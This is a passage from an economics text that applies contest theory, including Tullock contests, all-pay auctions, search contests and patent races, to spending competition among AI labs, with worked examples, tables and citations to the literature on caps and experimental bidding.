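The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half. For two labs competing for a given prize, spending is therefore highest when they are evenly matched and falls as the result becomes more predictable.

Two labs might be unevenly matched because winning is worth more to one of them. A lab whose parent company owns a search engine and a cloud business can use the best model in more products than a lab that sells only the model. With two labs, *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both, so their budgets are in the same ratio as their prizes. At *r* = 1, their chances of winning are in that ratio too. The table makes the two prizes increasingly unequal while keeping their average at $150 billion.

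| Prize for A, prize for B | A's chance of winning | A spends | B spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion, $150 billion | 50% | $37.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $75 billion |
| $200 billion, $100 billion | 67% | $44.4 billion | $22.2 billion | $66.7 billion |
| $250 billion, $50 billion | 83% | $34.7 billion | $6.9 billion | $41.7 billion |

B spends less because it has less to gain. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions*, their review of the theory, that this lets the stronger player spend less too. In the last row, A spends less than it would against an equal, even though its prize has grown by $100 billion. Total spending would still rise if A's prize grew while B's stayed the same.

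The stronger lab can do better in a contest than in a free coin toss for the prize. Corchón finds that this is true for a player whose prize is more than 1 + √2, or about 2.4, times its rival's. In the last row, A expects to keep $174 billion from the contest after its spending, but only $125 billion from the toss. This gives the stronger lab a reason to refuse an agreement that would cap both budgets and leave the odds even.

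The labs may also differ in how much they get from each dollar. Suppose both would gain $100 billion by winning, but at equal spending one would win 80% of the time, perhaps because its researchers are better. Corchón shows that at *r* = 1 both labs spend the same amount, which is the prize times the product of their chances of winning. Each therefore spends $16 billion, compared with $25 billion when the odds are even and $9 billion when they are 90 to 10. An analyst who saw two labs with equal budgets could not conclude that they were equally likely to lead.

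The budgets of any number of labs with the same *V* add up to *rV* × (1 − *H*), where *H* is the sum of the squared market shares. Economists call *H* the Herfindahl index and use it to measure market concentration. Zhang and colleagues report that *H* averaged 0.35 across developers on OpenRouter in the last quarter of their archived data, close to the 0.33 for three equal labs. At *r* = 1, labs with an *H* of 0.35 would together spend 65% of the prize.

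### Deriving decisiveness from scaling laws

These results all depend on *r*, and in the AI market there is a way to work out where it comes from. Scaling laws are regularities in how models improve with the resources that go into training them. Suppose capability rises by the same amount each time a lab multiplies its compute by a given factor:

Capability = *a* + *b* × log of compute

Here *b* is the capability gained from one log point of compute, a 2.7-fold increase, and *a* reflects how good the lab's methods are.

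In Zhang and colleagues' logit demand model, sales are proportional to e^(*θ* × capability) when prices and other features are equal, with *θ* again standing for buyers' sensitivity to capability. Putting the scaling law into this expression gives e^(*θa*) × compute^(*θb*). If all the labs have equally good methods, the first factor cancels when we divide by the total, leaving

Lab *i*'s market share = compute of *i*^(*θb*) / sum of every lab's compute^(*θb*)

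This is Tullock's formula with *r* = *θb*, so decisiveness is the sensitivity of demand multiplied by the capability gained per log unit of compute. If every lab pays the same price for compute, spending can replace compute in the formula without changing the shares. A lab with better methods has a larger *a*, which multiplies its odds at any given budget but leaves *r* unchanged.

Jia and colleagues note that the logit and Tullock forms differ only by a logarithmic transformation. The scaling law provides that transformation. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use the logit form to model two AI firms whose shares of profit depend on the difference between their technology levels.

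The logit model also includes customers who buy from none of the leading labs, such as users of freely available models. Their choice adds a constant to the denominator. The budget rule still holds, with *p* as the lab's share of the whole market. For the late part of their sample, Zhang and colleagues give shares of 27% for each of three leading developers and 19% for everything else. At *r* = 1, a lab with 27% of a $300 billion market would spend $59 billion, compared with $66.7 billion if the three labs split the whole market equally.

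### A rough estimate of r

Zhang and colleagues do not estimate *r*, but their figures can be used for a rough illustration, with the *θ* of 2.74 and the capability growth of 1.03 standard deviations a year used earlier. Between 2024 and 2025, spending on research compute rose by 0.73 log points at OpenAI, roughly doubling, and by 1.01 at Anthropic. If this spending explained all the progress, a log point of spending would buy between 1.0 and 1.4 standard deviations of capability. Multiplying by 2.74 gives an *r* of 2.8 to 3.9, far above the level at which three equal labs together spend the full value of the prize.

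That estimate of *r* is too high if capability would have improved even on an unchanged budget. Better algorithms let a lab reach the same capability with less compute, and better chips make each unit of compute cheaper. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 1.25 log points a year, or 71%. If the cost of training a model to that level falls just as fast, a lab's effective budget grew by about 2.0 to 2.3 log points, and each log point raised capability by only about half a standard deviation. The estimate of *r* then falls to between 1.2 and 1.4.

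OpenRouter's buyers switch more easily than most customers, so their *θ* is probably higher than the whole market's. If half of a lab's revenue came from customers only a quarter as sensitive to capability as they are, the average *θ* would be 1.71 and *r* would fall further, to between 0.8 and 0.9.

| Assumptions | Capability per log point of spending | *r* | Share of the prize that three equal labs spend |
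|---|---|---|---|
| Spending explains all progress | 1.0 to 1.4 | 2.8 to 3.9 | All of it on average, if they behave alike |
| A fixed budget also buys more each year | 0.46 to 0.52 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 83% to 95% |
| The same, and half of revenue comes from less mobile customers | 0.46 to 0.52 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 52% to 59% |

The adjustment for cheaper capability is the weakest step. The 71% fall is in the price customers pay to use a model, and much of it may come from models becoming cheaper to run rather than cheaper to train. A smaller fall in training costs would mean a higher *r*. If a lab also discovers better algorithms through its own experiments and keeps them secret, they are part of what its training budget buys, and *r* should be closer to its value in the first row. If rivals soon copy them, every lab's model improves and market shares stay roughly the same.

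Decisiveness also differs between uses of AI. Zhang and colleagues estimate *θ* at 3.0 in programming and 0.5 in trivia. With the second row's assumptions, *r* would be about 1.4 to 1.6 in programming and below 0.3 in trivia. A lab that sells mainly to programmers therefore has more reason to match a rival's budget than one whose customers ask simple questions. Across the whole marketplace, *θ* fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute the fall to buyers concentrating on a few frontier models that differed little in capability.

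Even OpenRouter's customers switch models gradually. In a typical week they make about 12% of the remaining adjustment, so after eight weeks a better model has had about two thirds of its eventual effect on sales. If a rival catches up within two months, the lab never gets the full increase in sales, which lowers the return on outspending that rival.

The labs' 2025 accounts do not show which row is right. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that OpenAI had about $3.6 billion of revenue left after paying for inference and spent $8.3 billion on research compute. Anthropic had about $1.5 billion left and spent $4.1 billion. In equilibrium no lab spends more than it expects to earn, whatever the value of *r*. In this model, spending more than twice the revenue left after inference makes sense only if the labs were competing for a much larger market in later years, and nobody can observe what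 they expected that market to be worth.

### The case for the formula, and the missing measurements

Tullock chose his formula for convenience, but in 1996 Stergios Skaperdas showed that it is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions. As Corchón sets them out, any rival that spends something has some chance of winning, and spending more raises a rival's own chance and lowers everyone else's. Only spending matters, so if two rivals swap budgets, they also swap chances. If only some of the rivals compete, the spending of those left out has no effect, and the relative odds of those who remain stay the same. Finally, multiplying every budget by the same factor doesn't change anyone's chances, so it makes no difference whether the labs count in dollars or euros.

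Corchón finds the condition about relative odds debatable, and gives a sports league as a counterexample. Team 1 reliably beats team 2, but its results against team 3 are unpredictable. With all three in the league, teams 1 and 2 each finish first half of the time. If team 3 withdraws, team 1 always wins, so the odds between teams 1 and 2 are no longer even. The AI equivalent would be a lab whose departure mainly helped the rival most like it, such as another specialist in coding.

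Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when a new model version enters an application, such as a coding tool, that already uses several others. Versions close to the new one in capability lost no more than versions further away, as the condition implies. Versions from the same developer as the new one appeared to lose more, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out equal losses. The condition therefore seems a fair approximation for these buyers, though the researchers could see only each application's ten most-used models.

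The condition that multiplying every budget by the same factor leaves the odds unchanged is harder to defend for AI. If every leading lab doubled its compute, their models would all improve, and some users of freely available models would probably switch to them. That would raise the leading labs' combined chance of making a given sale.

Another defence is based on how research works. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which each firm pays for a number of independent experiments and the firm with the best result wins. A firm that runs twice as many experiments as a rival is twice as likely to win, so *r* is exactly 1. In the scaling-law argument, *r* can take other values because capability follows predictably from spending and the uncertainty lies in customers' choices. Training a frontier model involves both lucky discoveries and predictable returns to scale, and neither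 argument shows how to combine them.

Other contest success functions give different predictions. In the contest studied in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), where the cost of effort rises with its square, contestants spend a larger fraction of the prize as the prize grows. In Tullock's contest, where costs are proportional to spending, that fraction stays constant. If AI profits turn out to be ten times larger than today's forecasts, the labs would keep the same percentage of the prize under Tullock's formula but a smaller percentage under the alternative.

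Whichever function is right, economists rarely have a good measurement of how decisive spending is. Jia and colleagues list poor data and endogeneity among the problems of estimating a contest success function. Endogeneity arises here because labs with better prospects may also choose larger budgets, so comparing spending with success would attribute to money results that came partly from talent. And if the leading labs all spent about the same amount, even complete budget data would show little about what happens when one spends more. Fudenberg and Koh handle the uncertainty by trying different values for the corresponding parameter in their model to see how far each firm develops the technology before it stops.

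## All-pay auctions, in which the highest spender takes the prize

An all-pay auction removes luck from Tullock's contest. Every lab pays its bid, and outspending a rival by a single dollar is enough to win. AI labs would be in this position if a model's quality depended only on its training budget and every customer bought the best model, but neither condition quite holds. The auction corresponds to an infinite *r*, far above even the highest of the rough estimates. Economists still find this extreme case useful, and *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) lists research races among its uses.

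### Why no fixed budget is an equilibrium

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of $100 billion and each correctly predicts the other's budget. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, show that at least one lab would always want to change its budget. If both spend but one spends less, that lab loses its money and would do better to spend nothing. If only one lab spends, it could spend less and still win. If they spend the same positive amount, either could win outright by adding a dollar. If neither spends, either could win the prize with a token budget.

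The labs can be in equilibrium only if neither can predict the other's budget, which means that they choose at random. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the rival spends less than *x*. A lab that spends *x* then expects a profit of *F*(*x*)*V* − *x*. As with any mixed strategy, all the budgets it might choose must give the same expected profit. Budgets close to zero almost never win and cost almost nothing, so that common profit must be zero. Setting *F*(*x*)*V* − *x* equal to zero gives

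*F*(*x*) = *x* / *V*

Each lab is therefore equally likely to choose any budget between zero and *V*. With a prize of $100 billion, each spends $50 billion on average, twice as much as in Tullock's contest with *r* = 1. Together they spend $100 billion on average, the full value of the prize, so each lab's expected profit is zero. If the loser also earns something regardless of what it spends, *V* is again the prize gap, and each lab's expected profit equals the loser's earnings.

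These are averages, and a single contest can turn out differently. On average, the winner spends $66.7 billion and comes out $33.3 billion ahead, while the loser loses $33.3 billion. The two budgets add up to more than $100 billion half of the time, and to more than $150 billion one time in eight. Labs may therefore each have chosen sensibly even if together they spent more than the prize was worth. Better evidence of a mistake would be a single lab that spent more than the prize, or losses that persisted across many contests.

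With *n* equal labs, a lab has to outspend all *n* − 1 rivals to win, so the condition becomes *F*(*x*)^(*n*−1) = *x*/*V*. Three labs competing for $300 billion spend $100 billion each on average, but each spends less than $75 billion half of the time. Their total spending still averages $300 billion, whereas in Tullock's contest adding labs raises the total.

Three or more equal labs need not behave alike. Baye and colleagues found infinitely many equilibria. With three labs, there is one in which two always compete, while the third stays out half of the time and otherwise spends at least $75 billion. In another, the third lab never enters. Total spending averages $300 billion in every equilibrium, so an observer could predict this average without knowing how many labs would take part.

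Hillman and Samet identify two reasons why labs might together spend less than the prize is worth. One is risk aversion, since a lab that dislikes gambling will pay less for the same chance of winning. The other is a minimum budget, which is realistic for frontier training. If two labs want a $100 billion prize and each must spend at least $20 billion to compete, each stays out 20% of the time. The chance that neither enters and the prize goes unclaimed is therefore 4%, which lowers expected total spending to $96 billion, $4 billion less than the prize. As the number of labs grows, this shortfall approaches the $20 billion minimum budget.

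### When one lab has more to gain

Now suppose winning is worth $300 billion to lab A and $200 billion to lab B. B will never spend more than $200 billion, so A can guarantee victory by spending slightly more than that, for a profit of almost $100 billion. In equilibrium, A's expected profit is $100 billion and B's is zero.

Each lab must randomise its budget in a way that leaves the other indifferent between budgets. B breaks even on average with a budget of $*x* billion if A spends less than that with probability *x*/200. A is therefore equally likely to choose any budget up to $200 billion, and spends $100 billion on average. For A to expect a net gain of $100 billion at every budget in this range, B must spend less than $*x* billion with probability (100 + *x*)/300. At *x* = 0 this is one third, which is the chance that B stays out. When B enters, it also spends $100 billion on average,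 so its overall average is $66.7 billion.

A wins two thirds of the time. Together the labs spend $166.7 billion on average, less than the $200 billion they would spend if both had B's prize. As in Tullock's contest, the weaker lab spends cautiously, so the stronger one can win for less money.

The table compares the all-pay auction with Tullock's contest, using the same three pairs of prizes as before.

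| Prize for A, prize for B | A's chance of winning the auction | B's chance of staying out | Total spending, all-pay auction | Total spending, Tullock with *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion, $150 billion | 50% | 0 | $150 billion | $75 billion |
| $200 billion, $100 billion | 75% | 50% | $75 billion | $66.7 billion |
| $250 billion, $50 billion | 90% | 80% | $30 billion | $41.7 billion |

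Equal labs spend twice as much in an all-pay auction as in a contest where luck plays a part. Very unequal labs spend less in the auction, because the weaker lab usually gives up when only money matters, whereas luck would give it some reason to try.

The same mathematics applies to labs that differ in ability. Baye and colleagues point out that a contestant with higher costs behaves like one with a smaller prize. Suppose labs A and B would each gain $300 billion from winning, but B has to spend $1.50 to match each dollar that A spends. B then competes as if its prize were $200 billion. Both labs spend $100 billion on average, but A wins twice as often as B and earns all of the expected profit.

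A third lab with a prize below $200 billion would not enter. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses this result to explain why few groups take part in lobbying contests and why they spend so little compared with what is at stake. A third lab with exactly B's prize might enter, but this would not raise expected total spending. If it and B behave alike, the total falls slightly, from $166.7 billion to about $161.5 billion.

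### What randomising could mean for an AI lab

As in the stag hunt, the probabilities can represent each lab's uncertainty about its rival. Each lab may have private reasons for its choice, such as a promising or disappointing research result. It then has a definite best budget, but its choice looks random to everyone else. Baye and colleagues note that the auction is the limit of many games with this kind of uncertainty, as the uncertainty becomes small. This interpretation also fits Pichai's fear of underinvesting better than literal randomising does, since a lab that was randomising would expect the same profit from any budget in its range.

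Public announcements appear to undermine this interpretation, because labs and their cloud partners disclose data centres long before the chips arrive. If B could see A's final budget and respond in time, neither lab would randomise. If the prize were worth $100 billion to each lab, B would outbid any budget below that, so A would have to spend the full $100 billion or withdraw. If it were worth $300 billion to A and $200 billion to B, A could commit $200 billion and B would stay out.

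Announcing a data centre reveals a lab's capacity but not its training budget, because the lab can move chips between training and serving customers. A rival that knows the data centre's size still has to guess how much of it the lab will use to improve its next model, and how effectively. A lab's spending choices are therefore plausibly hidden from rivals when it trains models, but much less so when it builds data centres.

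The available figures cannot settle whether labs randomise their spending. In 2025 OpenAI spent about twice as much on research compute as Anthropic. If two equal labs were randomising, a gap of at least two to one would appear half the time, so this one is unremarkable. Changes over time are a slightly better test. If each lab drew a fresh budget every year, it would cut its spending about one year in six even if the prize tripled annually. Both labs increased their research compute from 2024 to 2025, and their total compute spending has kept growing. That looks more like a sustained plan than a series of independent draws, although such a short run of increases could easily occur by chance.

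### Caps that raise spending

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows that limiting what each rival may spend can increase total spending when one rival values the prize more than the other. The paper models a two-bidder auction with a maximum bid. If both bid the maximum, each wins half of the time. The table applies the paper's formulas to two labs, one that values the prize at $300 billion and one that values it at $200 billion.

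| Cap on each lab's budget | Expected total spending | A's chance of winning | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $166.7 billion | 67% | $100 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | $166.7 billion | 67% | $100 billion | 0 |
| $90 billion | $180 billion | 50% | $60 billion | $10 billion |
| $50 billion | $100 billion | 50% | $100 billion | $50 billion |

Without a cap, B holds back because A can always outspend it. Under a cap of $90 billion, A can't outspend B if B spends the maximum. B can then spend $90 billion for an even chance of $200 billion, which is worth $100 billion, so it always competes and both labs spend the maximum. Any cap between $83.3 billion and $100 billion raises total spending. A looser cap changes the pattern of spending but not the average. At $150 billion, each lab spends either less than $100 billion or exactly $150 billion.

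A cap below $83.3 billion reduces total spending, and with a cap below $50 billion both labs earn more than they would without one. The leader would therefore oppose a moderate cap but welcome a strict one. If the two prizes are equal, a cap never raises total spending.

A cap can also bring in a lab that would otherwise stay out. Suppose a third lab has a prize of $180 billion and would spend nothing without a cap. With a cap of $58 billion, it can profit by entering, because a one-in-three chance of winning $180 billion is worth $60 billion. Che and Gale show that there is an equilibrium in which all three labs spend the maximum, for a total of $174 billion, more than the other two would spend without a cap.

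A limit on chips would act like this cap if it set the same maximum for every lab, as a regulator might do by restricting training compute. Limits on finance usually restrict the weaker lab more, because lenders offer it less. Suppose that B can raise only $50 billion and A faces no limit. A can win by spending slightly more than $50 billion, so B stays out five times in six, and expected total spending falls to about $48 billion. Whether a limit raises or lowers spending depends on whether it holds back the leader or the follower.

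The result also depends on how strictly the cap binds. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, study a cap that contestants can exceed at extra cost. If any lab can get more chips than its quota by paying double, the labs spend the same amount on average as they would without a quota and have the same chances of winning, but they get less compute for their money. This is because each lab chooses how much money to risk, and the higher price doesn't change what winning is worth.

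This result assumes that both labs face the same costs. In a reply also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (2006) show that even a flexible cap raises total costs if it burdens the stronger side more. A chip quota could do this if the leader relied on buying chips while its rival relied on more efficient methods. The quota would then raise total costs by making the race closer.

Customer loyalty could reverse the result that a cap can raise spending. In the original model, the prize always goes to the higher spender. In *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine let the politician who awards the prize favour one side. They find that once a cap binds, tightening it always reduces expected spending. Buyers who prefer one lab's model when two are equally good resemble that politician. An equal limit on each lab's chips is therefore less likely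 to raise spending in a market with loyal customers than in one where everyone switches to the best model.

### Bidding in turn, and searching for a better model

People often compare the AI race to the dollar auction, a game the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Bidders take turns, and each can see the other's bid. Someone who has bid 90 cents and been outbid at 95 can stop and lose 90 cents, or bid a dollar and hope to break even. The rival then faces the same choice, and the bidding can go well past a dollar.

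In an all-pay auction the labs commit their budgets at the same time, so no rational lab spends more than the prize is worth. In the dollar auction, bids rise in stages, so money already spent is sunk and only the next increase matters. A lab that has spent $120 billion on a $100 billion prize may rationally spend another $10 billion if that gives it a good chance of winning. AI labs also raise their budgets in stages, so the dollar auction partly fits them. But a theory of escalation has to explain when rivals drop out, and the one-round auction cannot do that.

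A different model reaches the same total as the all-pay auction without any randomising. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's *Search Contests* (2026), each contestant pays for one attempt after another, sees how good each result is, and decides when to stop. The best final result wins. With *N* contestants, a prize *W* and a cost *c* per attempt, each contestant in the symmetric equilibrium stops at the first result good enough to be in the top fraction

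*Nc* / *W*

of all possible results. For three labs, a $300 billion prize and attempts that cost $5 billion, the fraction is 5%. Each lab therefore needs 20 attempts on average and spends $100 billion, and the three together spend the whole prize. A lab that stops at the threshold is sure to lose, because its rivals' final results are all better. If trying again had a positive expected profit, the lab would reject that result and raise its threshold, so in equilibrium the expected profit is zero. The labs follow a fixed rule, and their budgets differ only because some are luckier than others.

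Labs keep some profit if they can make only a limited number of attempts. With two labs, a $100 billion prize and at most two attempts each at $5 billion per attempt, Ozdenoren and Erkurt's formulas give total spending of about $17.6 billion when a lab can go back to its first result. Each lab then keeps about $41 billion. A shortage of time or chips would therefore protect profits if it limited how many models a lab could try, but cheaper attempts would not if their number were unlimited.

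In the unlimited version, each lab's expected profit equals the prize for last place. If the prizes for three labs are $180 billion, $60 billion and $60 billion, the labs spend $120 billion in total and each expects a profit of $60 billion. Prizes of $120 billion, $120 billion and $60 billion give the same result. If the prizes are $180 billion, $100 billion and $20 billion, total spending doubles to $240 billion and each lab expects a profit of only $20 billion.

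Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI labs tuning the design of their models as a similar but inexact case. In their theoretical model, the prize is fixed. A real lab earns more from a better AI model even if its rank doesn't change, and several labs can profit at once.

### A model of the race to general AI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, use what they call an all-pay contest to study teams competing to invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve any kind of problem as well as a human. All teams pay, but the highest spender doesn't necessarily win. If a team spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, the team succeeds with probability

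*a* × *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

Here *a* is the team's best possible chance of success and *b* reflects how hard the problem is. This is close to Tullock's formula with *r* = 1, except that both teams may fail.

Naudé and Dimitri's main result is that only the strongest team competes. Suppose the prize is $300 billion and *b* is $40 billion for both teams, while *a* is 0.8 for team A and 0.6 for team B. A spends $200 billion and succeeds two thirds of the time, while B spends nothing. They conclude that the number of serious competitors will stay small, which they consider good for safety.

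The result assumes, unusually, that each team maximises its chance of winning and cares about profit only enough to avoid an expected loss. A therefore keeps spending until its expected profit is zero, and B cannot compete without expecting a loss. If A maximises profit instead while B still puts winning first, the paper's formulas give an equilibrium in which A spends $45 billion and B, the weaker team, spends about twice as much, $95 billion. The forecast of few competitors therefore depends on the leading lab putting winning ahead of profit.

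Naudé and Dimitri also consider a second prize for a useful system that falls short of AGI. If A has at most an extra 20% chance of earning $60 billion this way, it raises its budget from $200 billion to $212 billion. A guaranteed payment to the loser lowers spending in Tullock's contest, but the second prize raises it here because a team has to invest to have a chance of winning it.

Their policy proposals follow from these payoffs. A tax on the winner that rises with how "unfriendly" its AGI is would reduce investment, and in the example a rate above 83% would stop A from competing. They also recommend that governments offer second prizes by buying AI innovations on conditions that encourage cooperation and safer design. They acknowledge that public control becomes more urgent because second prizes also make AGI more likely to arrive. Teams in the model do not choose how safe to make their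 systems, so it cannot show whether higher spending would make those systems safer. The tax would also require a government to measure friendliness reliably.

### How people bid in experiments

In laboratory tests, groups bidding in all-pay auctions usually spend far more than the theory predicts. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, divided 120 economics students into fifteen groups of 4, 8 or 12 and ran ten rounds with each group. The prize in each round was 100 points, worth about $1.35, and everyone saw all the bids after each round.

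In equilibrium, total bids should exceed the prize in about half of the rounds, but they did so in 141 of 150. Groups of four bid a total of 250 points on average in the first round and 205 in the last. Groups of twelve began at 490 and fell to 240. Only four of the 120 students made a profit, and 102 lost money.

The theory did better at predicting how many people would stay out. In the last round, about 20% of bids were near zero in groups of four, 50% in groups of eight and 66% in groups of twelve, compared with equilibrium predictions of 20%, 50% and 63%. The excess spending came from people who did compete. The winning bid was at least 90 points in 129 rounds, and in eight of those it was above 100, which guaranteed a loss.

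Experiments with two bidders have often found total spending close to equilibrium, while larger groups tend to overspend. People also overspend in Tullock contests, as in Millner and Pratt's experiment with *r* = 1. *An experimental investigation of overdissipation in the all pay auction* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker, 2010) found that repetition reduced overspending but did not eliminate it. Bids matched the equilibrium only when the experiment combined repetition with a change in how actively people took part.

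A taste for gambling could explain the high bids, but Gneezy and Smorodinsky calculate that it would have to be implausibly strong. Another theory assumes that people choose better bids more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. It fits the early rounds, when larger groups spent more in total, but not the later ones, when group size hardly affected the total. In other experiments, bids clustered near zero and near the full prize, which could happen if people take more risks to avoid a loss than to increase a gain.

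Simple mistakes should matter less for a corporate board, which has advisers and months to decide. But a lab sets few budgets of this kind, and the prize changes each time, so it has less chance to learn than students who played ten identical rounds. Risk-taking to avoid a loss is more likely to carry over from the experiments to labs, particularly to a lab that has fallen behind and would have to write off what it has spent. With three to five leading labs, the race also looks more like the experiments with groups of four than those with two bidders, though the stakes in the four-person experiments were also tiny.

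Boards may also overspend without making an error, because some founders want to be first for its own sake. If two labs compete for a profit of $100 billion but each values winning at $125 billion, they will together spend $125 billion on average. The same happens if executives treat each dollar of investors' money as costing them only 80 cents. In either case, the two labs' shareholders would together lose $25 billion on average. Better forecasts would not prevent this, because the executives would be getting what they wanted.

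## Patent races, in which spending buys an earlier finish

In an all-pay auction, spending decides only who wins, but in a patent race it also brings the expected finish forward. Patent races are named after the patent that gives the first inventor the sole right to sell an invention. If a given budget always led to the same finishing date, the highest spender would always finish first and the race would be an all-pay auction. In the main models surveyed in *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum, 1989), the date of discovery instead depends partly on luck.

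### Discovery as a random arrival

These models describe a lab's progress by its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that it has not yet done so. A lab with a hazard rate of *h* a year waits 1/*h* years on average, and its chance of success by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*). At a hazard rate of 0.4, the average wait is two and a half years and the chance of success within one year is 33%. The hazard rate depends on what the lab spends and not on how long it has been trying, so a lab that has tried for years without success is as likely to succeed in the next year as a new lab that spends the same amount.

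If the labs' efforts are independent, their hazard rates add up. When lab A has a rate of 0.4 per year and lab B a rate of 0.8, the combined rate is 1.2 per year. The first discovery then comes after ten months on average, and B makes it two thirds of the time.

Let *a* be the combined hazard rate of a lab's rivals and *i* the discount rate. If the first lab to finish wins a prize *V*, the lab's expected prize in today's money is

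*V* × *h* / (*h* + *a* + *i*)

The discount rate *i* has the same effect as one more rival with a hazard rate of *i*, because delay and losing the race both reduce the lab's expected payoff.

### Paying once, at the start

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumes that each firm pays for all its research at the outset. A lab that spends *x* therefore expects a profit of *Vh*/(*h* + *a* + *i*) − *x*. It gains from spending more until the last dollar adds exactly a dollar to the expected prize:

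*V* × *h*′ × (*a* + *i*) / (*h* + *a* + *i*)² = 1

Here *h*′ is the extra hazard that one more dollar buys. Faster rivals give the lab more reason to hurry, which raises the numerator of the fraction, but they also make it more likely that the lab's spending will be wasted, which raises the denominator. The fraction increases with *a* if *h* is greater than *a* + *i*, and decreases if *h* is smaller. A first rival can therefore lead a lab that had no rivals to spend more. Once there are two equal labs, each faces rivals who are together at least as fast as it is, so another entrant makes each lab spend less.

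Suppose the prize is $240 billion, the discount rate is 10%, and an outlay of *x* billion dollars buys a yearly hazard rate of 0.1 × √*x*, so quadrupling the outlay doubles the hazard rate. A lone lab spends $18.4 billion. Two labs spend $29.8 billion each, three spend $25.8 billion each and four spend $21.7 billion each. Although each lab spends less as the number grows beyond two, the first discovery still comes sooner, after 11 months on average with two labs and about six with four, because each added lab raises the combined hazard rate by more than the other labs' spending cuts lower it.

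### Paying until someone wins

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, change when the firms pay. Each lab now spends *x* a year until one of them makes the discovery, and its expected profit is

(*Vh* − *x*) / (*h* + *a* + *i*)

This change reverses Loury's result. Let *v* be the value to a lab of being in the race, which is its expected profit from now on. A lab that makes the discovery gains *V* but gives up *v*, because its race is over. It therefore raises its spending until

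*h*′ × (*V* − *v*) = 1

An added rival lowers *v*, the value of continuing to race, because the rival might take the prize at any moment. This widens the gap between winning now and continuing to race, so each lab spends more. The rival also shortens the race, so a lab pays its yearly budget for less time and a high budget costs less in total. In Loury's model the lab doesn't get this saving, because it pays the full amount at the start.

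With the same prize, discount rate and hazard formula, but with *x* now in billions of dollars a year, the condition becomes √*x* = (*V* − *v*)/20. For a lone lab, *v* is $160 billion, so √*x* is 4 and the lab spends $16 billion a year. When two labs race, *v* is $74 billion for each, so √*x* is 8.3 and each spends $69 billion a year. The table compares these cases with three racing labs and with two labs that cooperate to maximise their joint profit.

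| Labs | Each spends per year | Average time to discovery | Expected total spending, in today's money | Total expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $16 billion | 30 months | $32 billion | $160 billion |
| Two, cooperating | $9 billion | 20 months | $26 billion | $180 billion |
| Two, racing | $69 billion | 7 months | $78 billion | $148 billion |
| Three, racing | $94 billion | 4 months | $94 billion | $138 billion |

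Two cooperating labs do better than one because spending at each lab has diminishing returns, so splitting the same budget between them buys more progress. Racing raises yearly spending more than sevenfold but only triples expected total spending, because the race ends sooner.

In this model, competition reduces profit without eliminating it. Ten racing labs would each spend $129 billion a year and still expect a combined profit of $125 billion. That total stays above $120 billion however many labs join, but each lab's share shrinks towards zero. Lee and Wilde include a fixed cost of entry, which can use up most of this profit. If each lab had to pay $40 billion to start, three labs would together keep only $18 billion, and a fourth would expect to lose money by entering.

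Loury shows that profit can also fall to zero with a limited number of firms if research has increasing returns at first, meaning that a small programme achieves less per dollar than a medium-sized one. Frontier training plausibly has such returns, because a lab with a tenth of the necessary compute may have no chance of winning.

### Owned clusters and rented compute

A cluster that a lab buys outright resembles the outlay in Loury's model, because the cost is sunk even if a rival finishes next month. Salaries and compute rented by the month resemble the spending in Lee and Wilde's model, because a lab can stop paying for them when the race is over.

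Which model fits better depends on whether the lab can stop paying, not on whether it owns the chips. A five-year lease with minimum payments is economically close to Loury's outlay, even though the lab pays monthly. Much of the compute that Anthropic has committed to rent may belong in this category. A purchased cluster that the lab can resell or use to serve customers is closer to Lee and Wilde's case.

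The two models therefore predict different responses when a well-funded new lab enters a race that already has several. One predicts that existing labs will order less of whatever they must commit to in advance, and the other that they will spend faster on experiments and staff they can cut later. A lab could do both in the same year, so its total training budget could move either way. In Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, firms choose how many projects to run and how much effort to put into each, and the market's total research does not depend on the number of firms.

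### Harm to the rival, and duplicated work

In the example, two racing labs earn $32 billion less than two cooperating labs because each ignores the harm it does to the other's chances. If lab A makes the discovery, it gains $240 billion but gives up its place in the race, which is worth $74 billion, for a net gain of $166 billion. Lab B also loses its place, worth another $74 billion, so the two labs together gain only $92 billion. Lab A therefore sets its budget as if finishing now were worth nearly twice what it is worth to both labs combined.

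Duplicated work is a separate source of waste. The example adds the labs' hazard rates together, which assumes that they pursue independent approaches. Labs that keep their results secret may repeat each other's experiments and failures. If the two labs' work overlapped completely, they would finish no sooner than one of them would alone. At $69 billion a year each, the average wait would double to more than 14 months and their joint profit would fall from $148 billion to $66 billion. An agreement to limit budgets would address overspending but not duplication, which the labs could reduce by sharing results.

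Both original models imply that competing firms invest more than would maximize their joint profit. *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development*, a 1978 doctoral thesis by Lee, who co-wrote the second model, reports that rivals invest more than a monopolist running the same number of projects. Loury adds that free entry attracts too many firms when returns to investment increase at first, because an entrant ignores the profit it takes from firms already in the race.

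### When a race spends too little

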